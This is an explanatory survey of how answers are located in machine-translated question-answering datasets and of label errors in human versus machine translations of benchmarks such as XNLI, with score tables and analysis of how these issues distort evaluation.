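
In extractive question answering, the answer must occur word for word in the passage, so the dataset builder has to find it again after translation. Inference datasets avoid this problem because the label is a separate word, such as "neutral", that the translator can copy unchanged. A model trained on misplaced answers learns to reproduce the errors, such as giving answers that are one word too long, and it loses points for them even when it has understood the passage.

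### Why the answer goes missing

The simplest procedure is to translate the passage, question and answer separately, then search for the translated answer in the translated passage. *EuSQuAD* (García-Pablos, Perez and colleagues, 2024) applied this procedure to SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, and found that 62% of the translated training answers did not occur verbatim in the Basque text.

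One of their examples concerns the Normans, who gave their name to Normandy "in the 10th and 11th centuries". The marked answer, "10th and 11th centuries", became *X. eta XI. mendeak* when translated into Basque on its own. In the translated passage, it became *X. eta XI. mendeetan*, because Basque expresses "in" with a word ending. Both translations are correct, but searching the passage for the translated answer fails because the endings differ.

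Newer translation systems have the same problem. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) describes a commonsense test whose answer options also appear in the sentence. The test was translated with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Estonian has 14 grammatical cases, and the models usually put the separately translated options in the nominative, the dictionary form, regardless of the case the sentence required.

Word endings explain only some of the failed matches. Spanish nouns have no case endings, yet Carrino, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019), in *Automatic Spanish Translation of the SQuAD Dataset for Multilingual Question Answering*, could match only 46,260 of 87,599 answers (53%) directly. They point out that translation software translates each word based on the words around it, so a phrase can be translated differently on its own than in a sentence.

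### Discarding items, or aligning the words

A builder can discard the items that don't match. *Finnish SQuAD* (Nuutinen, Rastas and Ginter, 2025) reports that an early Finnish version of SQuAD 2.0 kept about 66,000 of some 92,000 answerable questions this way, even after steps to make matches more likely. Discarding also changes the mix of questions. In Spanish, the directly matched answers average three words, compared with four in the full dataset.

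Carrino and colleagues wanted to keep the other items too. Their method, translate-align-retrieve, works as follows:

1. Split the passage into sentences, and translate the sentences, the question and the answer.
2. Align each sentence with its translation, which means linking each English word to the Spanish words that correspond to it. A statistical program learns these links from pairs of translated sentences.
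3. Look for the translated answer in the translated passage, starting from the position that the alignment predicts. If it is there, mark it.
4. If not, collect the positions of all Spanish words linked to the English answer, and mark everything from the lowest position to the highest.

If the English answer covers words i to j, and a(k) is the position linked to word k, the last step marks

from min a(k) to max a(k), for k = i, …, j

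This rule handles changes in word order, but a single link to a distant word makes the marked answer too long. One English passage mentions "the Khitan-ruled Liao dynasty", and the answer to "Who ruled the Liao dynasty?" is "the Khitan". In the Spanish passage, the method marked the whole phrase *la dinastía Liao gobernada por Kitán*, probably because "the" was linked to *la* at the beginning and "Khitan-ruled" to the words at the end. For the Jurchen-ruled Jin dynasty, where the English answer was "Jurchen" without "the", the method marked only *gobernada por Jurchen*, "ruled by Jurchen".

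The method kept 87,595 of the 87,599 items, but this doesn't show that the answers are correct, because the last step returns an answer whether or not it is the right one. Other dataset builders have since adopted the approach. In *Development of Serbian QA Datasets through Prompt-Based Generation and Human Validation*, Rađenović, Kitanović and colleagues started from a Serbian SQuAD made with an adapted version of the method. That dataset contains errors and inaccurate terminology, they note, and better alignment would not correct the terminology.

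### Markers and coloured text

A dataset builder can mark the answer before translation instead of searching for it afterwards, but the mark may not survive. Lewis and colleagues used quotation marks this way for their machine-translated SQuAD. Nuutinen and colleagues report that putting a numbered marker around one answer at a time kept 90% of the answers in an unpublished Swedish version.

Translation software can drop a marker, though, and markers can make the translation worse, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*. Passages with many questions are harder still because they need many markers, some nested inside others.

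Nuutinen and colleagues put the English passages into Word documents and gave each answer its own colour instead of inserting anything into the text. Where two answers overlapped, the shared words got a separate colour. The team had the commercial service DeepL translate the documents with their formatting, then used the colours to find the translated answers and removed any punctuation at the end of them. They kept 90,233 of 92,749 answers, about 97%, and the translation cost roughly €20.

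They also checked 321 answers by hand. Of these, 280 (87.2%) were fully correct, 29 were too long, usually by one word, and 4 were too short. Another 7 had disappeared, and 1 differed only in punctuation. None was in an entirely wrong place.

More recent work trains the translation software to handle markers. Thennal, Biemann and Hatzel (2026), in *Just Use XML*, adapted the translation model NLLB with about 150,000 sentence pairs that contained XML tags, which are labels that mark parts of a text. Each answer gets its own lettered tag, so the dataset builder can tell the answers apart after translation. With plain square brackets, the builder has to work out again which answer is which.

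The table compares answers projected onto translations of the English passages of XQuAD and MLQA with the answers that professionals marked. It gives the F1 score for matched answers (%), where two answers match if their strings are at least 50% similar.

| Method | How it transfers the answer | XQuAD | MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awesome-align | Word alignment after translation | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| EasyProject | Square brackets, with adapted NLLB | 77.7 | 76.5 |
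| Gemma 3 27B | A general-purpose language model | 78.1 | 68.1 |
| LabelPigeon, the new method | XML tags, with adapted NLLB | 79.2 | 79.9 |

The 50% threshold is lenient. It would count "energía solar" as a match for "solar", although the exact-match score is zero. It can also reject a correct answer because the software chose a different word from the professional translator. The team manually checked 30 German passages and found 118 of 137 answers (86%) correct, close to the automatic score for German.

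Preserving many markers in one text remains difficult, and XQuAD passages contain more than nine marked answers on average. In a separate test with randomly placed tags, LabelPigeon preserved all the markers in 92.5% of sentences that had one, but in only 69.3% of sentences that could have several nested or overlapping ones. General language models also lose markers. Nuutinen and colleagues describe a Dutch medical translation project in which GPT-4 Turbo lost up to 5.9% of the annotations and Google Translate up to 1.7%. *CzechDocs* (2026) found that models did noticeably better when told explicitly to preserve the markup.

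The poor result for word alignment is not conclusive, because performance depends heavily on how the alignment is done. *The Devil Is in the Word Alignment Details* (Ebing and Glavaš, 2025) examined choices such as how to project spans of several words and which doubtful items to filter out, and found that with good choices alignment can match the marker methods. *TransAlign* (2025) takes its alignments from the part of a translation model that reads the source text, and outperformed popular aligners and a leading alternative on data in 28 languages. For medical terms, *ClinicalAligner26AM* (2026) reports character-level F1 scores above 0.95 in most settings. All three projects worked with labelled names and terms, which are often easier to delimit than answers to questions.

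### Searching for the most similar phrase

Some dataset builders locate the answer after translation by searching the translated text for the closest phrase. Cattan, Servan and Rosset (2022) compared short sequences of characters to build a French SQuAD, which they used to supplement native French training data in *On the Usability of Transformers-based models for a French Question-Answering task*. *IndicSQuAD* (2025) describes searching every possible span of the translated sentence for the one most similar to the translated answer.

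García-Pablos and colleagues searched for the separately translated answer by meaning as well as spelling. They used a language model to turn the answer and every sequence of words in the relevant sentence into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text). They then marked the sequence whose embedding was closest to the answer's. For *X. eta XI. mendeak*, the search correctly picked *X. eta XI. mendeetan*, with a similarity of 0.778. The same phrase without its first number scored 0.737.

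Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of model. BERTeus, trained only on Basque, splits words into fragments, while CANINE-s, a multilingual model, processes single characters. In manual checks of 200 items each, CANINE-s placed 77% of answers correctly and BERTeus only 50%, not much better than the 40% from literal matching. CANINE-s was trained on less Basque, but the team suspects that processing characters makes it less sensitive to changes in word endings. Another 17% of CANINE-s's answers overlapped the correct one, and the remaining 6% missed it, mostly landing directly beside it.

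The table compares how much each approach kept with how much of it was right.

| Dataset | Method | Items kept | Answers placed correctly in a manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, directly matched part | Discard unmatched answers | 53% | 90% of 67 |
| Spanish, full | Translate-align-retrieve | Nearly 100% | 50% of 227, before clean-up |
| Earlier Finnish | Matching after normalisation | 72% | Not reported |
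| Swedish | Numbered marker | 90% | Not reported |
| MLQA training baseline | Quotation marks | About 95% | Not reported |
| Finnish SQuAD | Coloured text | 97% | 87% of 321 |
| EuSQuAD | Embedding search with CANINE-s | 100% | 77% of 200 |

The percentages come from different languages and checkers, so small differences mean little. But a high share of items kept does not by itself show quality. Of the methods with a manual check, coloured text comes closest to combining a high share of items kept with high quality.

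### Answers that split or change form

Sometimes no single stretch of the translation corresponds to the answer. Thennal and colleagues give a Malayalam example in which a correct translation splits the marked phrase and separates its parts, and a Japanese example in which the natural translation omits the marked phrase, a pronoun. In the Finnish data, 2.6% of answers came out in separate pieces. The SQuAD format and the standard models built for it allow only one continuous answer, so Nuutinen and colleagues stored both the separate pieces and a single span from the first piece to the last. The single span works with existing software but includes words outside the answer.

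Marking answers before translation can make the software more likely to keep each one together. Thennal and colleagues argue that this is worth a slightly less idiomatic sentence. That may be true for training data, but in a test set, marking would add translationese to the words that determine the score.

Changes in word endings cause errors in scoring as well as in projection. If the reference is *X. eta XI. mendeetan* and a model writes *X. eta XI. mendeak*, three of the four words match, so F1 is 0.75 and exact match is 0, although the answer is right. For a one-word answer with a different ending, F1 would also be 0. An extractive model avoids this by copying from the passage, but a chatbot that writes its own answer may well use the dictionary form. Scoring scripts usually remove articles, but this doesn't help in Basque, where the article is part of the word.

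### The Spanish error count

Carrino and colleagues checked one randomly chosen article in the Spanish dataset, about Northwestern University, and found that 113 of its 227 items (50%) had wrongly marked answers. In 15 of them, the marked answer was in the wrong part of the passage. In the other 98, it overlapped the right answer but had the wrong boundaries. Later papers often describe half of the dataset as wrong based on this one article.

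The team judged 68 of the 98 overlapping answers acceptable, such as one where the method marked "(10.7%)" with its brackets instead of "10.7%". The remaining 30 and 15 others were unusable, which makes 45 items, or about 20%.

Even this figure may be too high for the whole dataset, because the article was unusually difficult. Only 67 of its 227 answers (30%) matched directly, compared with 53% overall. Three of the directly matched answers (4%) were unusable, compared with 42 of the 160 that needed alignment (26%). Applying these two rates to the full dataset gives about 15%, though one article is a weak basis for an estimate. After the count, the team also removed stray punctuation and words from neighbouring sentences, which should have lowered the rate further.

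Some of the errors came from the translation rather than the alignment. One question asks which CBS correspondent graduated from Northwestern's journalism school, and the English answer is Richard Threlkeld. The translation software skipped the part of the sentence that named him, and the method marked "NBC." as the answer instead. The Spanish passage doesn't contain the right answer, so no projection method could have found it.

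### What a loose boundary costs

Another question about the same school is how many Pulitzer Prize winners attended it. The English answer is "38", but the projected answer was "38 premios Pulitzer. Los", which includes the first word of the next sentence. Suppose a model gives this longer answer to a test question for which a professional marked only "38". Some scoring programs remove Spanish articles such as *los* and others don't, so the table shows both cases.

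| Model's answer | Spanish articles removed | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 premios Pulitzer. Los | No | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 38 premios Pulitzer. Los | Yes | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 38. | Either | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

Extra punctuation costs nothing, whereas extra words always cost the full exact-match point. Their effect on F1 depends on the length of the answer. If the reference has n words and the model gives all of them plus k more, then

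F1 = 2n / (2n + k)

One extra word lowers F1 to 0.67 for a one-word answer, but only to 0.86 for a three-word answer. Answers in the English part of MLQA average about three words.

A model trained on data with misplaced answer boundaries learns to reproduce them, because training rewards it for predicting exactly the marked start and end. If many numbers in the training set are marked together with the noun that follows, the model learns to include the noun. If a model finds the right place in all 100 test questions with one-word answers but adds a word in 20 cases, its exact match is 80 and its F1 is about 93 (80 + 20 × 0.67). Someone who looked only at exact match would conclude that the model fails to find the answer to a fifth of the questions.

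Nuutinen and colleagues found evidence of this. They made a second Spanish SQuAD with coloured text, trained the same Spanish model on each version, and tested both trained models on both versions. Each table cell gives EM / F1.

| Training set | Test set made by alignment | Test set made with coloured text |
|---|---|---|
| Made by alignment | 66.3 / 73.7 | 65.2 / 76.1 |
| Made with coloured text | 64.5 / 74.0 | 70.0 / 79.2 |

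On the aligned test set, the model trained on aligned data scores 1.8 points higher in exact match, although its F1 is slightly lower. On the other test set, it scores 4.8 points lower in exact match and 3.1 lower in F1. Its exact match is therefore higher than the other model's when the test set follows the same conventions for answer boundaries as its training data. The two versions of the data came from different translation software, so differences in style may also explain part of the gaps.

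Scores on machine-translated test sets call for caution because they partly measure how consistently the translation method places answer boundaries. Nuutinen and colleagues take a BERT-base model's higher F1 on the new Finnish SQuAD (73.7, compared with 61.9 on the earlier one) as a sign of better data, but each score comes from that dataset's own test items.

They also translated the Finnish data back into English, trained a model on it, and tested that model on the original English items. It scored 65.8 on exact match and 72.5 on F1, compared with 74.2 and 77.6 for a model trained on the original data. The larger fall in exact match fits the boundary explanation, but back-translated training text also differs in style from the original test text, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

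### The same translations with better-placed answers

The Basque dataset allows a cleaner comparison because its two versions have the same translated passages and questions and differ only in which model placed the answers. García-Pablos and colleagues trained three models on each version and on the original English, then tested them on 490 questions that native speakers wrote about Basque texts. The scores are F1 / EM, averaged over three runs.

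| Model | English training data (zero-shot) | Basque, answers placed by BERTeus | Basque, answers placed by CANINE-s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTeus, Basque only | 26.9 / 20.7 | 59.3 / 46.2 | 65.7 / 52.7 |
| IXAmBERT, Basque, Spanish and English | 62.8 / 51.7 | 55.3 / 42.9 | 65.1 / 51.3 |
| Multilingual BERT | 36.2 / 27.6 | 50.6 / 39.0 | 55.8 / 44.6 |

Placing answers more accurately in the translated training data raises F1 by 5 to 10 points and exact match by 6 to 8. For IXAmBERT, it also changes which transfer method has the higher F1. Training on translated data scores 7.5 F1 points below zero-shot transfer when answers are poorly placed and 2.3 points above it when they are well placed, though that lead is within the variation between runs and zero-shot remains slightly ahead on exact match. A researcher who had tried only the data with poorly placed answers would have concluded that translating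 the training data was harmful.

Once answers are placed fairly accurately, further improvements seem to matter less. Thennal and colleagues trained XLM-R on two translations of SQuAD, one using square brackets to mark the answers and the other using their XML tags, and tested it on MLQA. The average F1 scores were 66.13 with brackets and 66.15 with tags, even though the tags had placed answers more accurately. Exact match would show a difference in answer boundaries more clearly, but they did not report it for this test.

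### More data or cleaner data

Carrino and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on all of their Spanish data and, separately, on the cleaner half, in which answers were matched directly. On XQuAD, the model scored 77.6 F1 and 61.8 EM when trained on the full set, against 73.8 and 59.5 when trained on the cleaner half. Training on the full set also gave higher scores on MLQA. They suggest that the model tolerates noise and benefits more from extra data than from cleaner data.

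That is plausible, but the comparison changes both size and quality. The team did not test a random half of the full set with its errors left in, which would show how much the cleaner answers help at equal size. The results are consistent with loose boundaries, since the additional, noisier data raised F1 by 3.8 points on XQuAD but exact match by only 2.3.

Their MLQA results are more surprising when set beside those of Lewis and colleagues. The table gives scores on the Spanish test set.

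| Model | Training data | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | English SQuAD (zero-shot) | 64.3 | 46.6 |
| Multilingual BERT | Machine-translated, Lewis and colleagues | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Multilingual BERT | Machine-translated, directly matched half | 65.5 | 47.2 |
| Multilingual BERT | Machine-translated, full Spanish set | 68.1 | 48.3 |
| XLM | English SQuAD (zero-shot) | 68.0 | 49.8 |
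| XLM | Machine-translated, Lewis and colleagues | 65.2 | 47.8 |

Two research teams trained the same model on machine-translated SQuAD, a method called translate-train, and their results differ by 14 F1 points. One team's result is ten points worse than zero-shot transfer, and the other's is four points better. Translate-train is therefore not a fixed baseline, and a paper that reports beating it has to specify which translation software and projection method the baseline used.

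Answer placement probably does not explain most of the 14 points. XLM did much better than multilingual BERT with Lewis and colleagues' translated data, and Spanish is the only one of their six languages in which translation lowered multilingual BERT's F1. In Hindi, translation raised its F1 from 43.8 to 55.0. Something specific to that Spanish run may have gone wrong.

The ranking of multilingual BERT and XLM in the table also depends on the measure. Multilingual BERT trained on the full Spanish set beats zero-shot XLM by 0.1 points on F1, which Carrino and colleagues reported as a new best result, but trails it by 1.5 points on exact match.

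### Retraining results for question answering

In their 2020 retraining experiments, Artetxe and colleagues also applied their design to SQuAD. To place the answers in the translated versions, they used Carrino and colleagues' procedure with a different word aligner. The table gives averages over all languages, including English, as F1 / EM for MLQA and F1 for XQuAD.

| Training text | MLQA, RoBERTa, translate-test | MLQA, XLM-R, translate-test | MLQA, XLM-R, zero-shot | XQuAD, XLM-R, zero-shot |
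|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 61.8 / 40.3 | 61.9 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 54.0 | 79.0 |
| Back-translated through Spanish | 62.4 / 41.0 | 62.5 / 41.5 | 72.8 / 54.3 | 79.5 |
| Back-translated through Finnish | 62.3 / 40.9 | 62.2 / 41.2 | 72.2 / 53.6 | 78.7 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | – | 62.1 / 40.6 | 72.9 / 53.9 | 79.4 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | – | 61.9 / 40.4 | 72.4 / 53.3 | 79.3 |

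F1 rose by at most 0.6 points, compared with up to 4.6 points for accuracy on XNLI. Only the translate-test gains from back-translation are consistent across models and languages.

The authors attribute the difference to how people translated the test sets. Unlike XNLI's translators, XQuAD's worked on whole documents, and MLQA's saw the sentence containing the answer while they translated the question. Both groups could therefore use the same terms in the question as in the passage. In translate-test, software translates the question and passage separately, so their terms become inconsistent again, which would explain why the gains appear there.

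Misplaced answers may also have hidden part of the benefit of a closer match in style. Projection errors in each translated training set lower the score, while the closer match raises it. The authors suspect this happened with the machine-translated Spanish and Finnish sets, but the experiment measures only the net result.

The Finnish control also gave a different result on XQuAD. On XNLI's Spanish items, training on Finnish brought most of the gain that training on Spanish did, but on XQuAD's it lowered F1 from 82.7 to 81.4, while Spanish training raised it to 84.1. Here, the language of the training data seems to matter more than whether it is translated. Other languages fit this explanation less well, since Finnish training raised F1 by 2.2 points on Thai and 2.6 on Chinese.

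The cross-lingual transfer gap on XQuAD nevertheless shrinks with Finnish training:

- original English training: 88.2 − 78.0 = 10.2 points
- machine-translated Finnish training: 86.3 − 78.6 = 7.7 points

The gap shrinks mainly because the English score falls. The average of the other languages rises by only 0.6 points.

Answer placement also affects how transfer methods rank, because translate-test has to project answers at test time. The English model marks an answer in the translated passage, and software has to find the corresponding words in the original. When both models were trained on original English, RoBERTa with translate-test scored 10.9 F1 points below zero-shot XLM-R on MLQA, while the difference on XNLI was 3.3 points in accuracy. In Chinese, RoBERTa's exact match was 26.0, against 43.4 for XLM-R. Lewis and colleagues had no word alignments for Hindi, so they translated the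 English answers back, which often produced words that did not occur in the passage. Their Hindi F1 was 23.8 with translate-test and 43.8 with zero-shot multilingual BERT. An English model could have found the right answer in many of these passages and still lost the points when software translated it back into Hindi.

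## The same test items translated by people and by machine

The retraining experiments changed the training text and kept the professionally translated test set as the standard. Using it this way assumes that the translators preserved each item's meaning, so the label copied from English is still correct. Researchers can check this assumption by testing one model on two translations of the same English items, one by people and one by software. A higher score on the machine translation may point to errors in the human translation, but machine-translated text may also be easier for a model to process.

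### Four versions of XNLI

Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, trained XLM-R on the original English MultiNLI and tested it on four versions of XNLI. For Urdu, they were:

- Human translation: the Urdu items that professionals translated for XNLI.
- Human translation put into English: the same Urdu items after software has translated them into English, as in translate-test.
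- Machine translation: Urdu items that software translated from the original English.
- Back-translated English: the original English items after software has translated them into Urdu and back.

They repeated the tests after training XLM-R on back-translated English, a method that had raised scores on translated items in the earlier retraining experiments. The table gives average accuracy (%) for the 14 non-English languages. Google Translate produced the machine-translated test items.

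| Test version | Language the model reads | Original English training | Back-translated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Each of the 14 languages | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| Human translation put into English | English | 79.9 | 82.1 |
| Machine translation | Each of the 14 languages | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Back-translated English | English | 85.4 | 86.5 |

On the original English items, the model scored 89.3% and 89.2%.

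With original training data, XLM-R scores 3.7 points higher on Google's translations than on the professionals'. Back-translated training helps with both versions and still leaves a difference of 3.0 points. The difference also varies by language, as these results with original training data show:

| Language | Human translation (%) | Machine translation (%) | Difference (points) | Back-translated English (%) |
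|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.8 | 85.9 | 1.1 | 86.8 |
| French | 83.5 | 85.3 | 1.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese | 79.4 | 84.3 | 4.9 | 84.9 |
| Hindi | 77.2 | 82.1 | 4.9 | 85.1 |
| Swahili | 72.7 | 77.3 | 4.6 | 83.6 |
| Urdu | 74.0 | 81.8 | 7.8 | 84.8 |

The paper emphasises larger gaps, of 10.9 points for Swahili and 10.8 for Urdu. These figures compare the score on back-translated English with the better of the two scores on human translations. In both languages, the better score came from the items left in Swahili or Urdu, so the gaps compare a test in English with one in Swahili or Urdu. When both tests are in the same non-English language, Urdu still has the largest difference, but Swahili's is slightly smaller than Chinese's.

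A comparison entirely in English gives more support to the paper's claim that languages with little training text suffer most. Items that Google's software translated into Swahili and back into English score 11.7 points higher than items that a person translated into Swahili and the software translated back. The gap is 11.2 points for Urdu but only 2.9 for French. However, the software's own output is probably easier for it to translate than a person's.

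### Labels lost in human translation

To find out whether the labels still held, Agrawal and colleagues asked native speakers to relabel 200 randomly chosen items in each of English, Hindi and Urdu, as well as 200 of Google's Hindi translations and 200 of its Urdu translations. Two people labelled every item independently and reconsidered their disagreements, and a third settled those that remained. The last column of the table gives XLM-R's accuracy on the same version of the full test set, after training on the original English data.

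| Version | Original labels recovered (%) | XLM-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Hindi, human translation | 66.5 | 77.2 |
| Hindi, machine translation | 80 | 82.1 |
| Urdu, human translation | 60 | 74.0 |
| Urdu, machine translation | 71 | 81.8 |

Conneau and colleagues found that the rates for English and French in XNLI were only two points apart (85% and 83%) and concluded that the translations had lost no information. The new results show that this conclusion does not hold for Hindi and Urdu.

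One of the faulty Urdu items has the English premise "That was, that was a pretty scary day" and the hypothesis "It was a relaxing day", which is a contradiction. The translator translated "pretty scary" as *khoobsoorat*, "beautiful". A beautiful day may or may not be relaxing, so the translated pair is neutral. XLM-R predicted "neutral" and was marked wrong. In a Hindi item, "they were done speaking" became "they were speaking", and the model predicted "entailment" where the copied label was "contradiction".

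Label recovery was higher for the machine translations by 13.5 points in Hindi and 11 in Urdu. With samples of 200, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in either language. The 60% recovery for Urdu does not mean that 40% of the items have wrong labels. XLM-R matched the official label on 74% of the human-translated Urdu items, so if 40% of the labels were wrong, it would have had to reproduce many of the wrong ones. It could have done so partly by relying on cues such as negation words. The annotators were also probably stricter at times than the crowd workers who set the original labels.

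Annotators agreed less on the Hindi and Urdu items than on the English ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.64 for English, 0.43 for Hindi and 0.37 for Urdu. In most of the disputed pairs, one annotator chose "neutral" and the other did not, often because the hypothesis added a detail that the premise only suggested. Comparing English with Urdu therefore mixes damage from translation with differences between groups of annotators, so it is safer to compare human and machine translation within one language.

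Annotators also recovered fewer labels from Google's translations than from the English text. The result doesn't mean that software generally translates better than people into languages with little text online. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared human and language-model translations of 100 medical documents into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. On a five-point scale, raters gave the human translations 4.53 for medical accuracy and the model's 4.18. The difference in fluency was larger, at 4.33 against 3.86.

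### How much of the transfer gap remains

Agrawal and colleagues report that, for a model trained on back-translated data, the cross-lingual transfer gap on XNLI falls from 7 points to 2.7 when back-translated English replaces the human translations. The 7-point figure appears to come from an average that includes English. Without English, the gap is 7.5 points.

The 2.7 has a more serious problem. The back-translated items are in English, so the model no longer has to understand Urdu or Swahili, which is part of what the gap is supposed to measure. Machine translation into each language avoids this:

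- human translation: 89.2 − 81.7 = 7.5 points
- machine translation: 89.2 − 84.7 = 4.5 points
- back-translated English: 89.2 − 86.5 = 2.7 points

Replacing the professionals' text with Google's removes 3.0 points, or two-fifths of the gap. The other 1.8 points of the reported fall come from returning the items to English. The two languages with the largest gaps differ in this respect:

| Language | Gap on human translation | Gap on machine translation | Gap on back-translated English |
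|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 13.6 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Swahili | 14.5 | 10.3 | 3.8 |

In Urdu, most of the fall comes from changing the translator, while in Swahili most comes from returning to English. XLM-R therefore probably has serious trouble with Swahili that the figure of 3.8 doesn't reflect.

The 4.5-point gap is not necessarily the true one, because a machine-translated test may be easier than text that people would write.

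### Why machine translation may be easier

Machine translation tends to follow the wording of the English source closely, which may help a model that learned the task in English. Agrawal and colleagues looked for evidence of this in XLM-R's attention weights, which control how much each word influences the model's processing of the others. For items the model had labelled correctly in English, they measured how often words with high weights in English corresponded to words with high weights in the translation. In Urdu, the overlap was 0.428 for machine translations and 0.375 for human ones. In French, it was 0.611 and 0.594. As they acknowledge, literal translations produce more one-to-one word matches, so some difference would appear even if the human translations contained no errors.

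Consistent word choice may also help. Software often translates a repeated word the same way in both sentences of a pair, so machine translation could keep more of the word overlap that XNLI's translators reduced by translating the sentences separately.

The relabelling shows that in Hindi and Urdu, more labels are wrong in the human translations than in Google's. It does not show how much of the 4.9-point and 7.8-point score differences comes from those labels, and it did not cover the other 12 languages. A cleaner test would use only items whose labels native speakers had confirmed in both translations. If models still scored higher on the machine translations, wrong labels could not be the reason.

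An earlier experiment helps rule out another explanation, that models score higher on machine-translated test items because those items match machine-translated training data. *XNLI 2.0* (Upadhyay and Upadhya, 2023) translated both MultiNLI and the XNLI test set with Google Translate, and trained a smaller version of XLM-R separately on each language. When trained on English, the model averaged 73.1% on the original test set and 76.6% on the machine-translated one. The Urdu score rose the most, from 65.0% to 73.7%.

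Averaged over the 14 languages, scores rose by 3.6 points for models trained on Google's translations into the test language and by 3.8 points for the English-trained model. If scores had risen because the same software had translated the training and test data, the models trained on Google's translations should have gained more. The new test items were easier or had more accurate labels, regardless of what text a model was trained on. Upadhyay and Upadhya present the higher scores as an improvement in the dataset, but they support this with examples of mistranslation and did not relabel the items.

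The difference between the versions also depends on the task. Agrawal and colleagues found that XLM-R scored higher on PAWS-X items translated by NLLB than on human-translated ones by 4.9 points in Korean and 4.4 in Chinese, but 0.4 points lower in French. Korean and Chinese have plenty of training text, so scarcity alone cannot explain the pattern. For MLQA, the researchers translated only the questions and gave the model the English passages. The model scored 78.4 F1 both on Hindi questions translated into English and on English questions translated into Hindi and back. MLQA's translators had context, which may have prevented the kind of errors found in XNLI.

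### Results with newer models

The advantage of machine translation persists with better models. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer, all based on recent Gemma and Qwen models. The items came from XNLI and from Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test. Every model answered each item in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a new translation by a large language model.

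| Benchmark | English (%) | Human translation (%) | Language-model translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| Belebele | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |

Scores were higher on the machine-translated version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The gap to English fell from 10.0 points to 4.1 on XNLI and from 4.7 to 1.1 on Belebele. Some of the largest changes were in Vietnamese XNLI, where the gap fell from 14.4 points to 5.0, and Tamil Belebele, where it fell from 15.3 to 6.2.

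Du and colleagues think the language model's translations are easier because they stay close to the English, and they warn that test sets translated this way understate how much accuracy models lose outside English. That may be right, but they did not relabel the items. If the human versions of XNLI contain as many broken labels as the Hindi and Urdu samples suggest, the human translations overstate the loss. The real loss on XNLI could fall between the two estimates or outside them. The experiment also used only one translating model and at most 100 items per benchmark and language.

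Their wider results show that the choice of translator can distort a comparison between languages. On PAWS-X, the models lost between 2.0 and 8.7 points in the four languages with human translations, and at most 1.5 points in the nine languages that the team translated with a language model. Those nine include Swahili and Thai, in which the same models did clearly worse than in German or French on other tests. A table that mixed the two kinds of translation would make paraphrase detection look easier in Swahili than in languages with far more training text.

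Other comparisons find almost no difference. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) compares official and Google translations of 25 mathematics and reading questions from PISA, the international study of 15-year-old students, in 43 languages. PISA's organisers extensively adapt and check the official translations. Claude models averaged 92.3% on the official translations and 92.8% on the machine ones, and GPT-5.1 averaged 89.5% and 90.1%. Scores close to 100% could hide a difference, but the gap was still less than a point when GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning and scored only 78.9% and 79.8%. The result may not generalise, because the comparison used only 25 questions.

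Two studies found the opposite of the XNLI result. In *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets*, Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues (2025) compared human and machine translations into Finnish of ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions with four possible answers each. All seven models scored lower on the machine translation, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. The machine translation came from DeepL, which had processed the answers without the questions. It translated "period" in a question about the periodic table as a span of time, and left "rift" in English.

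The human version of this dataset also needed correction, even though a leading translation company produced it. A native speaker with experience in the translation business found that a significant portion of the first delivery was poor, and the team had the whole set revised.

The *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* likewise reports clearly lower scores on its machine translations than on translations by specialists. Machine translation lost the original meaning of up to 15.2% of the items whose meaning could be compared. But the specialists also corrected 89 of the 1,767 items because the English originals were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and they adapted 53 to Estonian culture. Part of their version's advantage therefore comes from better items rather than better translation.

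The studies suggest that the advantage of machine translation shrinks or reverses when people check the human translations carefully. XNLI's builders checked labels only in English and French, whereas the PISA, Finnish and Estonian versions went through a thorough review. This explanation is tentative, because the tasks, languages and software also differ.

### When machine translation overstates ability

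A machine-translated item can be too easy even when models score lower on average on the machine-translated set. One English WinoGrande item asks what filled a girl up if she "ate less beans than meat". In the machine translation into Estonian, the verb form fits only a singular noun, so "meat" is the only grammatical answer and a model can find it without common sense. The specialists reworded the sentence to remove the clue.

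Word choice can have the same effect. In a Finnish question about chameleons, the human translator used *saalistaa*, the verb for an animal hunting prey. DeepL used *metsästää*, which describes human hunting and is probably more common. The chat model Poro answered correctly only with DeepL's less accurate verb. The result was similar for a question in which the human translator used "lithospheric plates" and DeepL used the more familiar "tectonic plates", though both terms are correct. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues consider the machine version's score inflated in such cases, because a competent model should also know the rarer word.

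The team found these items by looking for large differences in the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so the items do not show how common such inflation is. In the Finnish test as a whole, mistakes that lowered scores outweighed this inflation.

### Whether the order of models changes

Differences in average scores between the human and machine translations matter less to someone choosing a model if every model gains or loses the same amount. In the Finnish comparison, larger models generally outscored smaller ones on both versions, and the team concludes that machine translation is adequate for comparing models on short multiple-choice questions. However, they also report that the base models, trained only to continue text, scored higher than their chat versions on the human translation but lower on the machine translation.

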